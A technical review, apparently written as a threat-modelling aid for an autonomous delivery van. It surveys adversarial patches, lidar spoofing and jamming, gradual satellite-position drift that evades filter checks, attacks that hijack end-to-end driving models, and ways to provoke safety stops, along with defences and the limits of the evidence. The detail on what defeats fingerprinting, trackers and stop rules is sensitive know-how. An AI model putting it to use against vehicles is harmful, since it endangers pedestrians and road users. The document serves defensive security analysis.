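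Shaped objects work against lidar as well as cameras. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a review of 121 papers on sensor attacks, describes 3D-printed shapes that lidar detectors miss, and reflective structures and ordinary cardboard that mislead them. The attacker has to build the shape accurately and put it in the right place. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) adds that such an object affects only a small part of the scene and that its effect depends on the particular model. Mirrors need less design work because they redirect the laser beam, but the road tests in *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) covered only low speeds, clear and dry weather, and one family of spinning lidars.

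### Do patches transfer between detectors?

An attacker without access to the van's detector can design a patch against a public detector and hope it also fools the van's. Huang and colleagues tested this approach in July 2026 with a repeating clothing pattern, seen from above as a roadside camera would see it. Their targets included several versions of YOLO, a family of fast detectors that process an image in one pass, and Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them. They also used D-DETR, a transformer.

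| Pattern made on | Tested on | People hidden |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO-v5 | YOLO-v2 | 87% |
| YOLO versions | Faster R-CNN | 4–30% |
| YOLO versions | D-DETR | 16–62% |
| D-DETR | YOLO versions | 74–75% |

In a separate comparison, plain white, grey and random patches hid about 6% of people from Faster R-CNN, so the weakest transfers in the table did no better than these patches. In the same comparison, the new pattern, made on YOLO-v2, reportedly hid 79% of people from Faster R-CNN. This figure is hard to reconcile with the 4–30% range, and an analyst should not rely on either until someone repeats the test.

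Newer detectors fared better. YOLO versions 8, 10 and 12 found at least 92% of people despite six earlier patches, all made for other detectors. The new pattern cut that to 64% on version 8 and 67% on version 10, but version 12 still found 92%. Huang and colleagues report 74.8% success against YOLO-v5 with printed clothes in front of a real surveillance camera. The van's cameras sit much lower, so that figure does not apply directly to them.

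In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) optimised one patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together, then tested it on a third detector, SSD. They pasted a patch onto the middle of every object in a standard image collection. SSD's mean average precision, which is average precision averaged over object types, was 52 with a white patch and 32 with the adversarial one. The 20-point difference is the fair measure of the attack, since any patch covers part of the object. They also photographed printed patches in real scenes, but give only example pictures of the results, without success rates.

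Other studies disagree about how well adversarial patches transfer between models. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports strong transfer in both directions between YOLO and Faster R-CNN. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), patches not optimised for object detectors lowered YOLO-v11's score of 46 by only about four points. Adding natural image noise lowered the score to 26, but there is no result for noise alone, so it is impossible to tell how much the patches contributed.

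Bad conditions can also make an attack look more effective than it is. In simulated sunshine, Huang and colleagues' YOLO-v2 pattern raised the miss rate from 6% to 42%. On a clear night, the miss rate reached 79%, but the detector missed 31% of people even without an attack. The van's operator should therefore record any success rate together with the detector the researchers used and how often it failed without an attack.

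### Altering the signal

Attacks on the signal need more equipment than a printed patch does, and most need accurate aim. The table summarizes Zhang and colleagues' findings on each kind of attack.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Aim | Physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light on or into a camera | A projector, laser or infrared lamp with a clear view | Create or mislabel objects, such as traffic lights | Alignment; projectors need darkness |
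| Laser spoofing of lidar | A laser of the right wavelength, aimed and often timed | Hide or create objects | Angle, distance, fog, rain, newer lidar designs |
| Radio spoofing of radar | A transmitter that imitates the radar's waveform | Hide, create or displace objects | Signal weakens with distance; hiding needs high power |
| Sound or electromagnetic interference | A loudspeaker or transmitter near the sensor | False motion readings, blurred images | Close range, alignment, shielding, background noise |
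| False satellite signals | A radio transmitter synchronised with the real signals | False position or time | Precision of about a metre; other positioning sensors |

Attackers can also combine the two entry points. One experiment in the review paired a patch with sound that disturbed the camera's stabiliser. The patch had no effect on the detector until the sound blurred the image, so an inspector who photographed the patch without the sound would have found it harmless.

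### Spoofing newer lidar

A lidar measures distance by timing an echo:

$$d = \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light and $t$ the time between sending a laser pulse and receiving its reflection. An object 30 metres away returns the pulse after about 200 billionths of a second. As *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) explains, the receiver cannot distinguish a real echo from any other light that arrives while it is listening. A well-timed false pulse creates a point in empty space, and a flood of pulses drowns out the real echoes.

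Early attempts to spoof lidar were weak. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) found that simply replaying false pulses created no obstacles in Baidu's Apollo driving software, because a real car returns far more points over a wider angle. By 2024, researchers had examined nine commercial lidars and found weaknesses in old and new generations, according to Newswise's *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks*.

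Newer lidars have two features that hinder attackers, although manufacturers added them to stop lidars from interfering with each other. Timing randomisation varies the moment of each pulse, so an attacker cannot predict where the lidar is pointing. With pulse fingerprinting, the lidar sends pulses in a pattern, such as a pair with a varying gap, and rejects echoes that do not match.

*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports the best road measurements. The researchers placed an automatically aimed laser beside a private test road, ten metres from a pedestrian. A person drove a car with a lidar on its roof towards them at up to 60 km/h, and the attack began when the car was about 110 metres away. Against a newer lidar without effective fingerprinting, flooding hid the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until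 the car was 20 metres away. The researchers take this as the braking distance at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time. With no attack, the detector found the pedestrian every time between 10 and 40 metres, so the laser caused nearly all of those misses.

In stationary tests, fingerprinting limited the effect of ordinary flooding, which removed at most about 20% of the points from two lidars with this defense. Sato and colleagues then concentrated the attack's power on the moments when the lidar scanned the target, which requires only a rough idea of the scan timing. The adapted attack removed 96% of the points from one lidar and all of them from the other.

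The road results for the adapted attack are less clear. At 60 km/h, it hid the pedestrian 100% of the time beyond 40 metres, 87% between 30 and 40 metres, and 50% between 20 and 30 metres. But even with no attack, the detector found the pedestrian only 53% of the time between 30 and 40 metres and 49% between 20 and 30 metres, so in the nearest range the attack added practically nothing to the detector's own failures. The strong evidence against fingerprinting comes from the stationary tests and the road results at longer distances.

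Creating a false object was harder than hiding a real one. Sato and colleagues made a false wall of about 1,000 points appear in front of a moving car, but only when the car used an older lidar that scans in a fixed order. Timing randomisation defeats this attack. They also assumed that the road was flat and straight and that the attacker knew the lidar's height, and they describe the equipment as expensive.

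Attackers can use electromagnetic interference, as well as lasers, to deceive lidar. Security Boulevard's *NDSS 2025 PhantomLiDAR Cross Modality Signal Injection Attacks Against LiDAR* (2025) describes tests on five commercial lidars in which the interference added points, removed points or switched the sensor off. Fingerprinting the laser pulses would not protect the electronics behind the receiver from this interference.

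### How a false position passes as a valid measurement

Vehicles usually combine satellite positioning with other measurements, such as wheel speeds and a match between lidar data and a stored map. A common tool for this is the Kalman filter, which predicts the vehicle's position and then corrects the prediction with each new measurement. In one dimension:

$$\nu = z - \hat{x}, \qquad \hat{x}_{\text{new}} = \hat{x} + K\nu$$

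Here $\hat{x}$ is the predicted position, $z$ is the measured position, $\nu$ is the difference between them, and $K$, between 0 and 1, is the weight the filter gives the measurement. Many designs reject a measurement if $\nu$ is too large.

That test stops sudden attacks. If the van's filter rejects gaps above one metre, a false signal that abruptly shifts the measured position two metres sideways has no effect. A "carry-off" attack starts by matching the real signals, gradually overpowers them, and then drifts away. Suppose $K$ is 0.1, the false position drifts by 2 centimetres per measurement, and no other sensor corrects the sideways position. The gap settles at 20 centimetres, well below the one-metre limit. After 100 measurements, the false position is 2 metres off and the van's own estimate is about 1.8 metres off, enough to put it in the wrong lane.

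In this example, the receiver decodes well-formed signals and the filter weighs them as its designers intended, so a self-test would find no fault. The assumption that a measurement close to the prediction is probably true fails because earlier false measurements have shaped the prediction.

A second source of absolute position, such as the lidar map match, would pull the estimate back toward the true position. Attackers therefore have to wait for moments when the satellite measurement outweighs the others, and Zhang and colleagues cite an attack that did so and caused deviations off the road. *The Ghost Navigator* (2025) examines how the vehicle's motion affects such attacks, comparing steady cruising, acceleration from a standstill, and turns. An operator who tests the van's positioning only at a constant speed could miss weaknesses that appear when it accelerates or turns.

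Attackers can also target the lidar match. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports the first real-world spoofing of a lidar-equipped robot's self-positioning over a long route. The attack in *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) no longer depends on the shape of the surroundings, but the attacker must still know the lidar's scan pattern. The defence proposed in the same paper suppressed sudden position errors, but it is still difficult to tune for an unfamiliar route.

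### Defences, and whether they survive an informed attacker

Researchers often test a defence against attacks designed before it existed. The harder test is an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to get past it.

Combining different types of sensor is a natural first defence, because a patch that fools the camera does not change the lidar's distance measurements. Tsai and colleagues warn that this defence is still weak against coordinated attacks on more than one sensor. Zhang and colleagues describe one physical object that hid from camera and lidar together, and another attack that altered only the lidar data but made it dominate the combined result. Of the 59 attacks on detection or positioning that they tabulated, researchers had tested only 4 against combined sensors. There is therefore little evidence about how well combining sensors works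 or how often attacks can defeat it, and many published success rates may not hold when a second sensor is added.

The rule for combining sensors also affects which attacks are hard. If the van brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker must deceive both sensors to hide an obstacle but only one sensor to fake an obstacle. If the van brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle, the reverse is true. No rule makes both attacks hard, so the operator has to decide whether missing a real obstacle or braking for a fake one is worse at a given speed.

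**Checks for physical consistency.** Software can check whether an object casts the expected lidar shadow, moves plausibly and persists from frame to frame. Many attacks fail these checks because they are imprecise or flicker. Memory of earlier frames helped in Huang and colleagues' tests. Their pattern succeeded 89% of the time against a tracker that relies heavily on new detections, but only 29% of the time against one that also compares appearance over time. The second tracker failed 15% of the time even without an attack. A carry-off attack is harder to catch because every step is plausible.

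Lidar flooding is easier to detect than to recover from. Sato and colleagues expect software to recognise the randomly scattered points that the attack leaves behind. But *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) notes that those points retain almost no information about the original scene, so the van could detect the interference and still be unable to locate the pedestrian.

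Zheng and colleagues compared 11 defences against 13 patch attacks on 11 detectors, using 94,000 images. Most of the defences find a suspected patch and blank it out. The three best, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard, raised average precision for detecting people from about 31 with no defence to about 76.

Adaptive attacks changed the ranking, and no method combined speed, strong protection and robustness to these attacks. PAD stayed relatively robust, partly because it uses a large, complex model that is hard to optimise against. However, it needs about 30 seconds per image, enough time for a van at 30 km/h to travel 250 metres, and in physical tests it sometimes mistook people for patches. NutNet takes 71 milliseconds but was more vulnerable to an informed attacker. DIFFender has a random element that makes it harder to attack, but it takes about 12 seconds. Two faster methods, Zmask and Jedi, stayed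 robust because they detect properties that a patch needs to work, so evading them weakens the patch. Their average precision was only in the fifties, however, so they offered less protection to begin with.

The detector NAPGuard flagged 378 of 525 images containing one older patch, but only 1 of 525 containing a pattern by Huang and colleagues, who had designed its smooth joins partly to avoid such detectors. Training on Zheng and colleagues' new, more varied collection of patches raised average precision under three defences by about 15 points, although one of them still scored only 22 against a garment pattern missing from the collection.

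In **adversarial training**, developers generate attacks during training and teach the model to answer correctly despite them. This prepares the model for an informed attacker, but only one who uses the kind of attack the developers simulated. Tsai and colleagues add that the method often requires a lot of computation, and Zhang and colleagues still regard adaptive attacks as a significant challenge for models trained this way.

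**Certified robustness.** A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch within stated limits can defeat it. ObjectSeeker, for example, systematically masks parts of the image so that some masked versions exclude the patch, wherever it is. The proof holds even if the attacker knows the method. With one patch in the image, however, ObjectSeeker reached an average precision of 69 on YOLOv3, against 87 for NutNet. The computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of patches, and the proof covers only a set number and size of patches, limits that a pattern over most of a person's clothing could easily exceed.

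**Defences inside the lidar.** Timing randomisation withstood the false-wall attack. Fingerprinting stopped simple flooding but failed against the adapted version. Stronger fingerprints would need more pulses, and Sato and colleagues note that the extra laser power could endanger people's eyes. The designers of the October 2026 lidar chip assume that the attacker knows how the defence works but cannot predict the random settings it picks for each shot, which is a better assumption than secrecy.

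### New entries for the van

Each attack below first crosses the boundary between the outside world and the van's sensors. This section omits radar spoofing because the van as described has no radar.

| Entry | Attacker must have | Assumption that fails | Response to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed pattern hides a person or vehicle | A similar detector and a printer | Objects look much as they did in training | Compare with lidar; retest after every detector change |
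| Mirror or shaped object misleads the lidar | An object and a place for it by the road | Surfaces reflect the laser in a familiar way | Compare with cameras |
| Laser hides a pedestrian | An aimed laser and a clear view | Light in the receiver is the lidar's own echo | Unpredictable pulses; alarm for scattered points |
| Laser creates an obstacle | The same, plus a predictable scan | Nobody knows where the lidar is looking | Timing randomisation; camera confirmation |
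| Satellite position drifts | A synchronised transmitter near the van | A measurement close to the prediction is true | Compare with map landmarks over longer periods |
| Interference triggers a safety stop | A strong light or radio source | A sensor alarm means a fault | Slow down and use the other sensors where safe |

Finally, an attacker can exploit the defences themselves. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, note that a hostile laser pulse and an accidental reflection can cause the same perception failure, so the van has to respond cautiously to either. But Ma's warning about imitated faults applies here too, because if every lidar alarm stopped the van, the parcel thief would only have to set one off.

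## When does a deceived model make the vehicle do something dangerous?

Most published success rates for patches and spoofed signals measure model-level success, which is how often one model gave a wrong answer. The van's operator needs to know about system-level success, meaning a change in what the whole vehicle does, such as driving through a stop sign or braking needlessly. A tracker, a memory of earlier detections, other sensors and the planner all affect how the vehicle responds to a detector's mistake. Any of them can cancel the mistake, and some can make it worse.

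### Why missed frames may change nothing

A detector examines each camera image separately, and a tracker links detections of the same object from one image to the next. The tracker typically starts a track after a few detections in a row and deletes it only after a longer run of misses. If the detector misses a tracked stop sign in a few images, the sign therefore stays on the planner's list of objects.

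Distance matters as well. A vehicle travelling at speed $v$ that slows at a rate $a$ needs a braking distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car travelling at 56 km/h needs about 20 metres to stop if it brakes hard at 6 m/s², and about 36 metres if it brakes gently at 3.4 m/s². To make the car run a stop sign, an attacker has to ensure that the tracker has no track of the sign when the car reaches its stopping distance. An attack that fools the detector only at five metres fails if the car began braking much earlier.

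In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested published stop-sign attacks against a whole driving system. They printed the altered signs, filmed them on a real road at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often each detector missed them. They then applied those miss rates to a simulated car with a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo software and standard controllers. One of the five combinations of attack and detector had a model-level success rate of 71%, but none of the five made the car run the stop sign in ten runs at each of three speeds from 40 to 56 km/h.

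The 71% figure was inflated to begin with because it is an average over nine distance ranges, and the detector, YOLO-v2, never found even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. Its miss rate without an attack, averaged the same way, was already 66%.

The car's resistance to the attacks also depended on its settings. When it braked gently, one of the same attacks made it run the sign at 56 km/h in 20% of trials with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with the settings from Autoware, another open-source driving system. Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to focus on the distances at which the car must decide, and the average violation rate rose from zero to about 70%.

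Results were worse for pedestrian detection than for sign detection. Collisions occurred in 47% of simulated runs with an existing T-shirt pattern and in 82% with a redesigned version. The comparison did not include a plain T-shirt, so the detectors may have missed the pedestrian in some of those runs even without the pattern.

The simulation dropped detections at random, frame by frame, which probably overstates the tracker's robustness. If each frame has an independent 50% chance of a miss, any given six frames are all misses only 1.6% of the time. Real misses tend to come in runs, because a pattern that fools the detector at one angle will usually fool it a moment later at almost the same angle, and long runs of misses cause the tracker to delete a track.

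*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) concludes that analysts should trace how an error spreads through the system before they judge an attack. It also notes that researchers carried out nearly all the attacks it reviewed without prior knowledge of the system, so the operator can't assume an attacker would need to know the van's tracker settings.

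### Published attacks on four commercial cars

The best evidence from production vehicles concerns traffic signs. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent cars from popular brands in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a paper for the 2025 NDSS security conference. They made sticker patterns with three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, using two public detectors as stand-ins for the cars' unknown ones. They put the stickers on stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs and drove past. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign to its driver when it should have.

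| Attack | Success on unfamiliar models in its original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The published success rates did not predict even how the attacks would rank. FTE had the highest published rate and had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its original paper, but it failed against all four cars tested here. The only two combinations that worked were both against the stop-sign function of the same car, and they succeeded in every run. An attacker who happened to choose either combination would therefore have had a 100% success rate, compared with the 6.67% average.

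Wang and colleagues ran each combination only three times, at 8 km/h, on the roof of a car park in afternoon sunshine. They tested only attempts to hide signs. They took their measurements from a driver-assistance display, so the results don't show whether a driverless vehicle would have stopped.

### Why memory of signs favours false ones

The researchers investigated why so many attacks failed and found that some of the cars store signs by location. They placed a sign in view of a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present until they had passed its position, whereas an ordinary tracker drops an object within about three seconds.

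Memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that two attacks fooled has it. Memory still has a large effect on an attack's odds of success, and that effect is easy to derive.

Suppose a vehicle has $m$ separate moments at which it could detect and memorise a sign as it approaches, and an attack succeeds at moment $j$ with probability $p_j$. To hide a real sign, the attack must succeed at every moment, because a single correct detection puts the sign into memory. To create a false sign, it has to succeed only once. If the moments are independent,

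$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} p_j, \qquad P_{\text{create}} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - p_j), \qquad m = \frac{d}{vt}$$

where $d$ is now the distance at which the vehicle can first detect the sign, $v$ is its speed and $t$ is the time it needs to memorise a detection.

Suppose the van approaches at 30 km/h, can detect the sign from 50 metres away and needs 0.3 seconds to store it in memory. The approach takes 6 seconds, or 20 intervals of 0.3 seconds. If the intervals are independent, an attack that hides the sign with 90% probability in each interval hides it for the whole approach with probability $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. An attack that creates a false sign with only 10% probability in each interval gets one stored in memory with probability $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%.

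At the 8 km/h of the car-park tests, the same approach would contain 75 moments, and the chance of hiding the sign would fall below 0.1%. The slow tests may therefore have made the cars look more resistant than they would be at normal speed.

The 20 moments are not really independent, since the camera sees the same pattern in much the same light throughout. If they behaved like four independent groups, hiding a sign would succeed 66% of the time and creating one 34%. If all 20 succeeded or failed together, the figures would be 90% and 10%, the same as for a single moment. Correlation therefore makes hiding a sign easier and creating one harder. An analyst who knows only the success rate per frame can't tell whether the chance of hiding the sign is nearer 12% or 90%.

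Average success rates also conceal where an attack is weak. With full knowledge of the detector, FTE succeeded on 89% of frames within five metres of the sign but only 3% between 15 and 20 metres. Its average was 47.5%, but when Wang and colleagues applied the formula for hiding and averaged the results over several speeds and memory times, they got 5.2%. For SIB, the choice of measure reversed the ranking of its two versions. Frame by frame, the version that hides signs was about three times as successful as the one that creates them, but the formulas gave 45% for hiding and 88% for creation. Nobody has yet checked the 88% figure on the cars.

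A designer could require two detections before the van stores a sign in memory. Using the figures above, which assume independence, this would lower the chance of creating a false sign from 88% to 61% but raise the chance of hiding a real one from 12% to 39%. A stored map of permanent signs is a better remedy because a sticker can't change it, although it doesn't cover temporary signs at roadworks.

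### Attacks on prediction and planning

Attackers can also target learned prediction and planning models, but success is harder to define for these attacks. *DTP-Attack* (2026) points out that a prediction model outputs a series of coordinates, whereas a sign is either detected or not. Someone therefore has to decide how large a prediction error counts as a successful attack. The attack in that paper needs only the model's final predictions, with no access to its internals or scores.

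Large errors in a planned path can look like normal driving. At one crossing in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026), the stronger of two attacks made one model's error at the end of its planned path about 110 times larger. The altered paths often left the lane or overshot a turn while remaining smooth and physically possible. A check only for impossible acceleration or steering would miss them. However, a vehicle that replans several times a second drives only the beginning of each path, and the errors were typically largest at the end.

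Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, attacked four generative end-to-end planners. These models start with a fixed set of candidate paths, as many as 16,384 in one case, and give each a learned score based on the camera images. The planner then takes the path with the highest score. An attack works as soon as

$$\ell_{\text{unsafe}} > \ell_{\text{safe}}$$

where $\ell$ is a path's score. If the two scores are close, a slight change to the image can replace a safe path with a completely different one. None of the four planners checks the chosen path afterwards.

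The tests used imperceptible changes to the front camera's pixels and visible patches on nearby vehicles. The table gives the share of scenes in which the planned path led to a collision that was the planner's fault.

| Planner | No attack → altered pixels | No attack → adversarial patch | Random patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% → 38.4% | 1.3% → 13.6% | 2.2% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% → 50.7% | 9.3% → 10.7% | 9.2% |
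| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% → 45.0% | 2.6% → 9.1% | 2.6% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% → 25.8% | 0.7% → 2.9% | 0.7% |

To achieve the larger figures, an attacker must be able to rewrite the camera feed inside the vehicle, and someone with that access may have easier ways to cause a crash. Patches had much less effect, and almost none on GTRS-DP. Both attacks also assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the planner. Software pasted the "physical" patches onto recorded images, where each covered half of a vehicle's outline.

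The test, NAVSIM, replays recorded traffic that does not react to the planner. A collision in this test means that a planned path runs into another road user, but a real vehicle might still correct itself at the next replanning step.

GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense also score each path for collision risk and other dangers, but they compute those scores from the same altered images. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest a separate safety filter after the planner. For the van, this filter should also use lidar data, because the altered images could otherwise mislead it too.

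### Closed-loop simulation

Closed-loop tests can show whether errors accumulate or correct themselves. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) ran such tests on two end-to-end models, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the open-source driving simulator CARLA. It simulated electromagnetic interference, blur from sound waves, and digitally inserted ghost objects, and left the other sensors untouched. The attacker had no access to either model. CARLA's driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with each collision or traffic violation.

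Blur in every frame cut Transfuser's score from 100 to 0.13. Blur in every eleventh frame, about twice a second, still cut it to 36. Less frequent interference did not always do less harm. Under the strongest electromagnetic interference, Transfuser scored 0.3 when every frame was hit, a perfect 100 when every fourth was hit, and 22 when every eleventh was hit. The researchers suspect that the result depends largely on whether the distortion covers something important. They tested only one route of 1,130 metres, so the results show that intermittent interference can cause serious failures but not how often it would.

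Interfuser has a safety controller that restricts its actions, and its score generally fell less under attack. But the controller also caused so many unnecessary stops that, with no attack, Interfuser ran out of time after 74% of the route and scored 74. Under continuous weak ghost objects, it finished the route with a score of 70, and the penalty corresponds to running one red light. The scores are almost equal, although the vehicle was too cautious without the attack and dangerous under it.

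An attacker can also lead a smoothly driving vehicle to the wrong place. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated an attacker's car that stays ahead of the victim and has a rear screen whose pattern changes according to how the victim steers. The paper tested the attack in the CARLA simulator on two end-to-end models, SimLingo, which includes a language model, and TCP, which does not. With each model, the attacker led the victim to a chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes. Across both models, the attack succeeded less often on longer routes, in 25 of 26 attempts with one junction but 20 of 26 with three.

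The attacker needs a suitable vehicle, street images of the area and either the victim's model or a similar one. Heavy rain and low sun weakened the attack. Smoothing suspicious parts of the image reduced complete hijacks of the TCP driving model from 13 to 9 out of 14, but in the four cases where it prevented a complete hijack, the victim still covered 98–99% of the attacker's route.

Hardly anything in the victim's driving would have raised an alarm. The hijacked car ran no red lights, braked hard less than half as often as in normal driving over the same routes, and made incomplete stops at two of five stop signs. A test that counted only crashes would have recorded most of these hijacks as successful journeys. As a simple countermeasure, the van's operator can compare each van's position with its assigned route, as long as the position comes from sources the attacker hasn't also falsified.

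### Model cars

Sun and colleagues also tried their patterns indoors on a small model car, with a phone as the attacker's screen. The car had instructions to go straight, and without a pattern it stayed within 1.4 degrees of straight. Patterns for turning left changed its average steering angle to about 20 degrees left, and patterns for turning right changed it to between 10 and 13 degrees right. The patterns can therefore affect steering when a real camera films a real screen. The researchers hijacked routes only in simulation and did not test a road vehicle.

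*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) compared several attacks on small camera-guided robots moving at 1–2 metres per second. Each attack had ten trials, each with five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds of attack. In all but one of the attacks, the attacker had already compromised the robot's software. The exception projected false lane lines onto the floor.

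| Attack | Average steering deviation | Loss of frame rate |
|---|---|---|
| Replace steering commands | 0.72 | 0.3% |
| Alter pixels with a repeated calculation | 0.42 | 68.5% |
| Project false lane lines | 0.27 | 4.0% |
| Delay or drop camera frames | Under 0.1 | About 75% |

The deviations are measured on the robot's own steering scale. Replacing commands affected steering the most and did not involve deceiving the perception model, which is a reason for the threat model to cover internal messages as well as cameras. The pixel attack slowed the robot mainly because it ran on the robot's own processor, so an outside attacker using a printed pattern would not cause that slowdown.

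Delayed frames barely changed the steering over eight seconds at walking pace. At 50 km/h a vehicle covers 14 metres in a second, so the same delay could matter far more. The robots had one camera and no specialised defences, so the measurements are most useful for recognising symptoms and of little use for estimating the chance of a crash on a road.

### Provoked stops

Sahu and colleagues trained a detector that correctly classified all 4,450 of their test samples, but it had been trained on every kind of attack in the test. They suggest that a vehicle could respond to an alarm by stopping safely. That might prevent a collision, but anyone who can set off the alarm can then stop the vehicle, which is all the parcel thief wants to do. Ma warned of the same attack on availability for watchdog programs.

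Nguyen and colleagues report that, on some small robots, dropped frames occasionally triggered emergency procedures and large changes to the steering commands sometimes triggered a conservative fallback mode.

An attacker may be able to exploit the planner without deceiving any sensor. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) searched three planners from Apollo and Autoware for cases in which harmless objects, such as cardboard boxes or parked bicycles beside the road, disrupted the vehicle's driving. They found nine flaws. Eight could keep the vehicle from reaching its destination, seven of them by stopping it permanently, and the ninth could cause an emergency stop. One flaw came from a 40-centimetre safety margin that Apollo added around roadside objects, even those outside the lane. If the gap between the margins was narrower than the car, the planner treated the lane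 as blocked, even though the car could have fitted between the objects.

These planners followed hand-written rules, and perception reported the objects correctly. A learned planner could acquire similar behavior from cautious demonstrations, but Wan and colleagues didn't test that. Their method is useful to the van's operator either way. They wrote down conditions under which a planner should always keep going, then automatically searched for arrangements of objects that met those conditions but still made the planner stop.

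Stopping also creates safety risks. When a vehicle gives up on driving normally, it enters what engineers call a minimal risk condition, which usually means slowing down or standing still. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) analyses public records of driverless vehicles that obstructed traffic and interfered with emergency services after such stops. These incidents were not attacks, but an attacker could cause one at a chosen place and time, for example at the exit of a fire station. Remote staff can't always fix the problem quickly. In a case Wan and colleagues describe, traffic cones that did not block the road held up a Waymo car for more than ten minutes, and two rounds of remote help made things worse.

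Designers have to balance the risk of missing real obstacles against the risk of stopping for false ones. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) tested a common compromise, braking hard only after an obstacle has appeared in three consecutive frames. This cut false emergency braking by 63.7%. With additional safeguards, collisions across all the scenarios fell by 68.9%.

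The three-frame rule works best against random errors, which rarely last for three frames in a row. An attacker who can sustain a false obstacle for three frames can still trigger the emergency stop. The rule also gives an attacker a new way to hide a real obstacle, because hiding it in one frame out of every three keeps the count of consecutive detections from reaching three. Even without an attack, at ten frames a second the rule delays braking by 0.2 seconds after the first detection, during which a van at 30 km/h travels 1.7 metres.

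A graded response reduces the conflict. Instead of stopping at every alarm, the van could slow until it can stop within the distance $s$ that its remaining sensors cover reliably:

$$v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le s$$

Here $t_r$ is the van's reaction time. With 10 metres of reliable coverage, a reaction time of half a second and gentle braking at 3.4 m/s², the van could continue at about 24 km/h, so the thief would have slowed it but not stopped it. If the van has no reliable coverage left, it still has to stop.

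The last fallback should not depend on the sensors under attack. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a "blind" safe stop that uses only wheel-speed and steering sensors, which a laser or a false satellite signal can't affect. The vehicle can't check whether the way is clear during such a stop, so it suits only the worst cases. According to the same review, current designs rarely include a rigorous analysis of how fail-safe actions depend on perception. The van's operator should trace each automatic stop to the signals that can trigger it and ask who could imitate them.

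### Which outcomes to record

A threat model should rate an attack by what the vehicle does. For each attack path, the van's operator could record these outcomes separately:

| Outcome | Measurement for the van |
|---|---|
| Harm to people | Collisions, and the smallest gap to a pedestrian or cyclist |
| Broken traffic rules | Each type of violation, counted separately |
| Wrong destination | Distance from the assigned route, even if the driving is smooth |
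| Lost service | Unnecessary stops, their location and length, and the number of vans affected |

Like detector scores, each figure needs a baseline without the attack and, for patches, another with a harmless pattern of the same size. Under the success measure used by Bouzidi and colleagues, random patches succeeded in 42–55% of driving logs, while collisions barely changed for three of the four planners. The entry should also name the setting, because a crash in a replay of recorded traffic, a turn by a model car and a missing symbol on a production car's display support different claims. Where the only evidence comes from simulation, the operator can test the most serious paths with its own van on a closed track.

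Frame-by-frame success rates are still worth collecting because they are easy to measure. The operator can measure them on every weekly release and repeat the closed-loop tests whenever a rate shifts or the tracker, planner or stopping rules change.

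## What changes when a vehicle or robot follows language?

The van's detector and planner, as described so far, do not process language. The detector recognises a stop sign as one kind of object, and the planner reacts to that object. The operator might add a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, to read temporary road signs and customers' delivery notes. A note such as "use the back gate" could then change where the van goes, but so could a sentence from someone with no right to direct it.

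### How words become commands

Robots and vehicles use language models at several levels. In some designs, the model breaks a request into steps and picks a stored skill for each, while conventional software controls the movement. In others, a vision-language model uses images of the scene to choose a broad action, such as braking. A vision-language-action model controls the movement itself. *Vega* (2026) presents a driving model that plans different paths through the same scene when given different instructions. *DrivingBench* (2026) gave general-purpose models a written objective and a set of tools for driving a Toyota Corolla through a course of small cones.

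In all these designs, text from different sources can end up in one model. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write the general form of a vision-language model as

$$y = f_l\big(f_v(I),\, f_t(p)\big)$$

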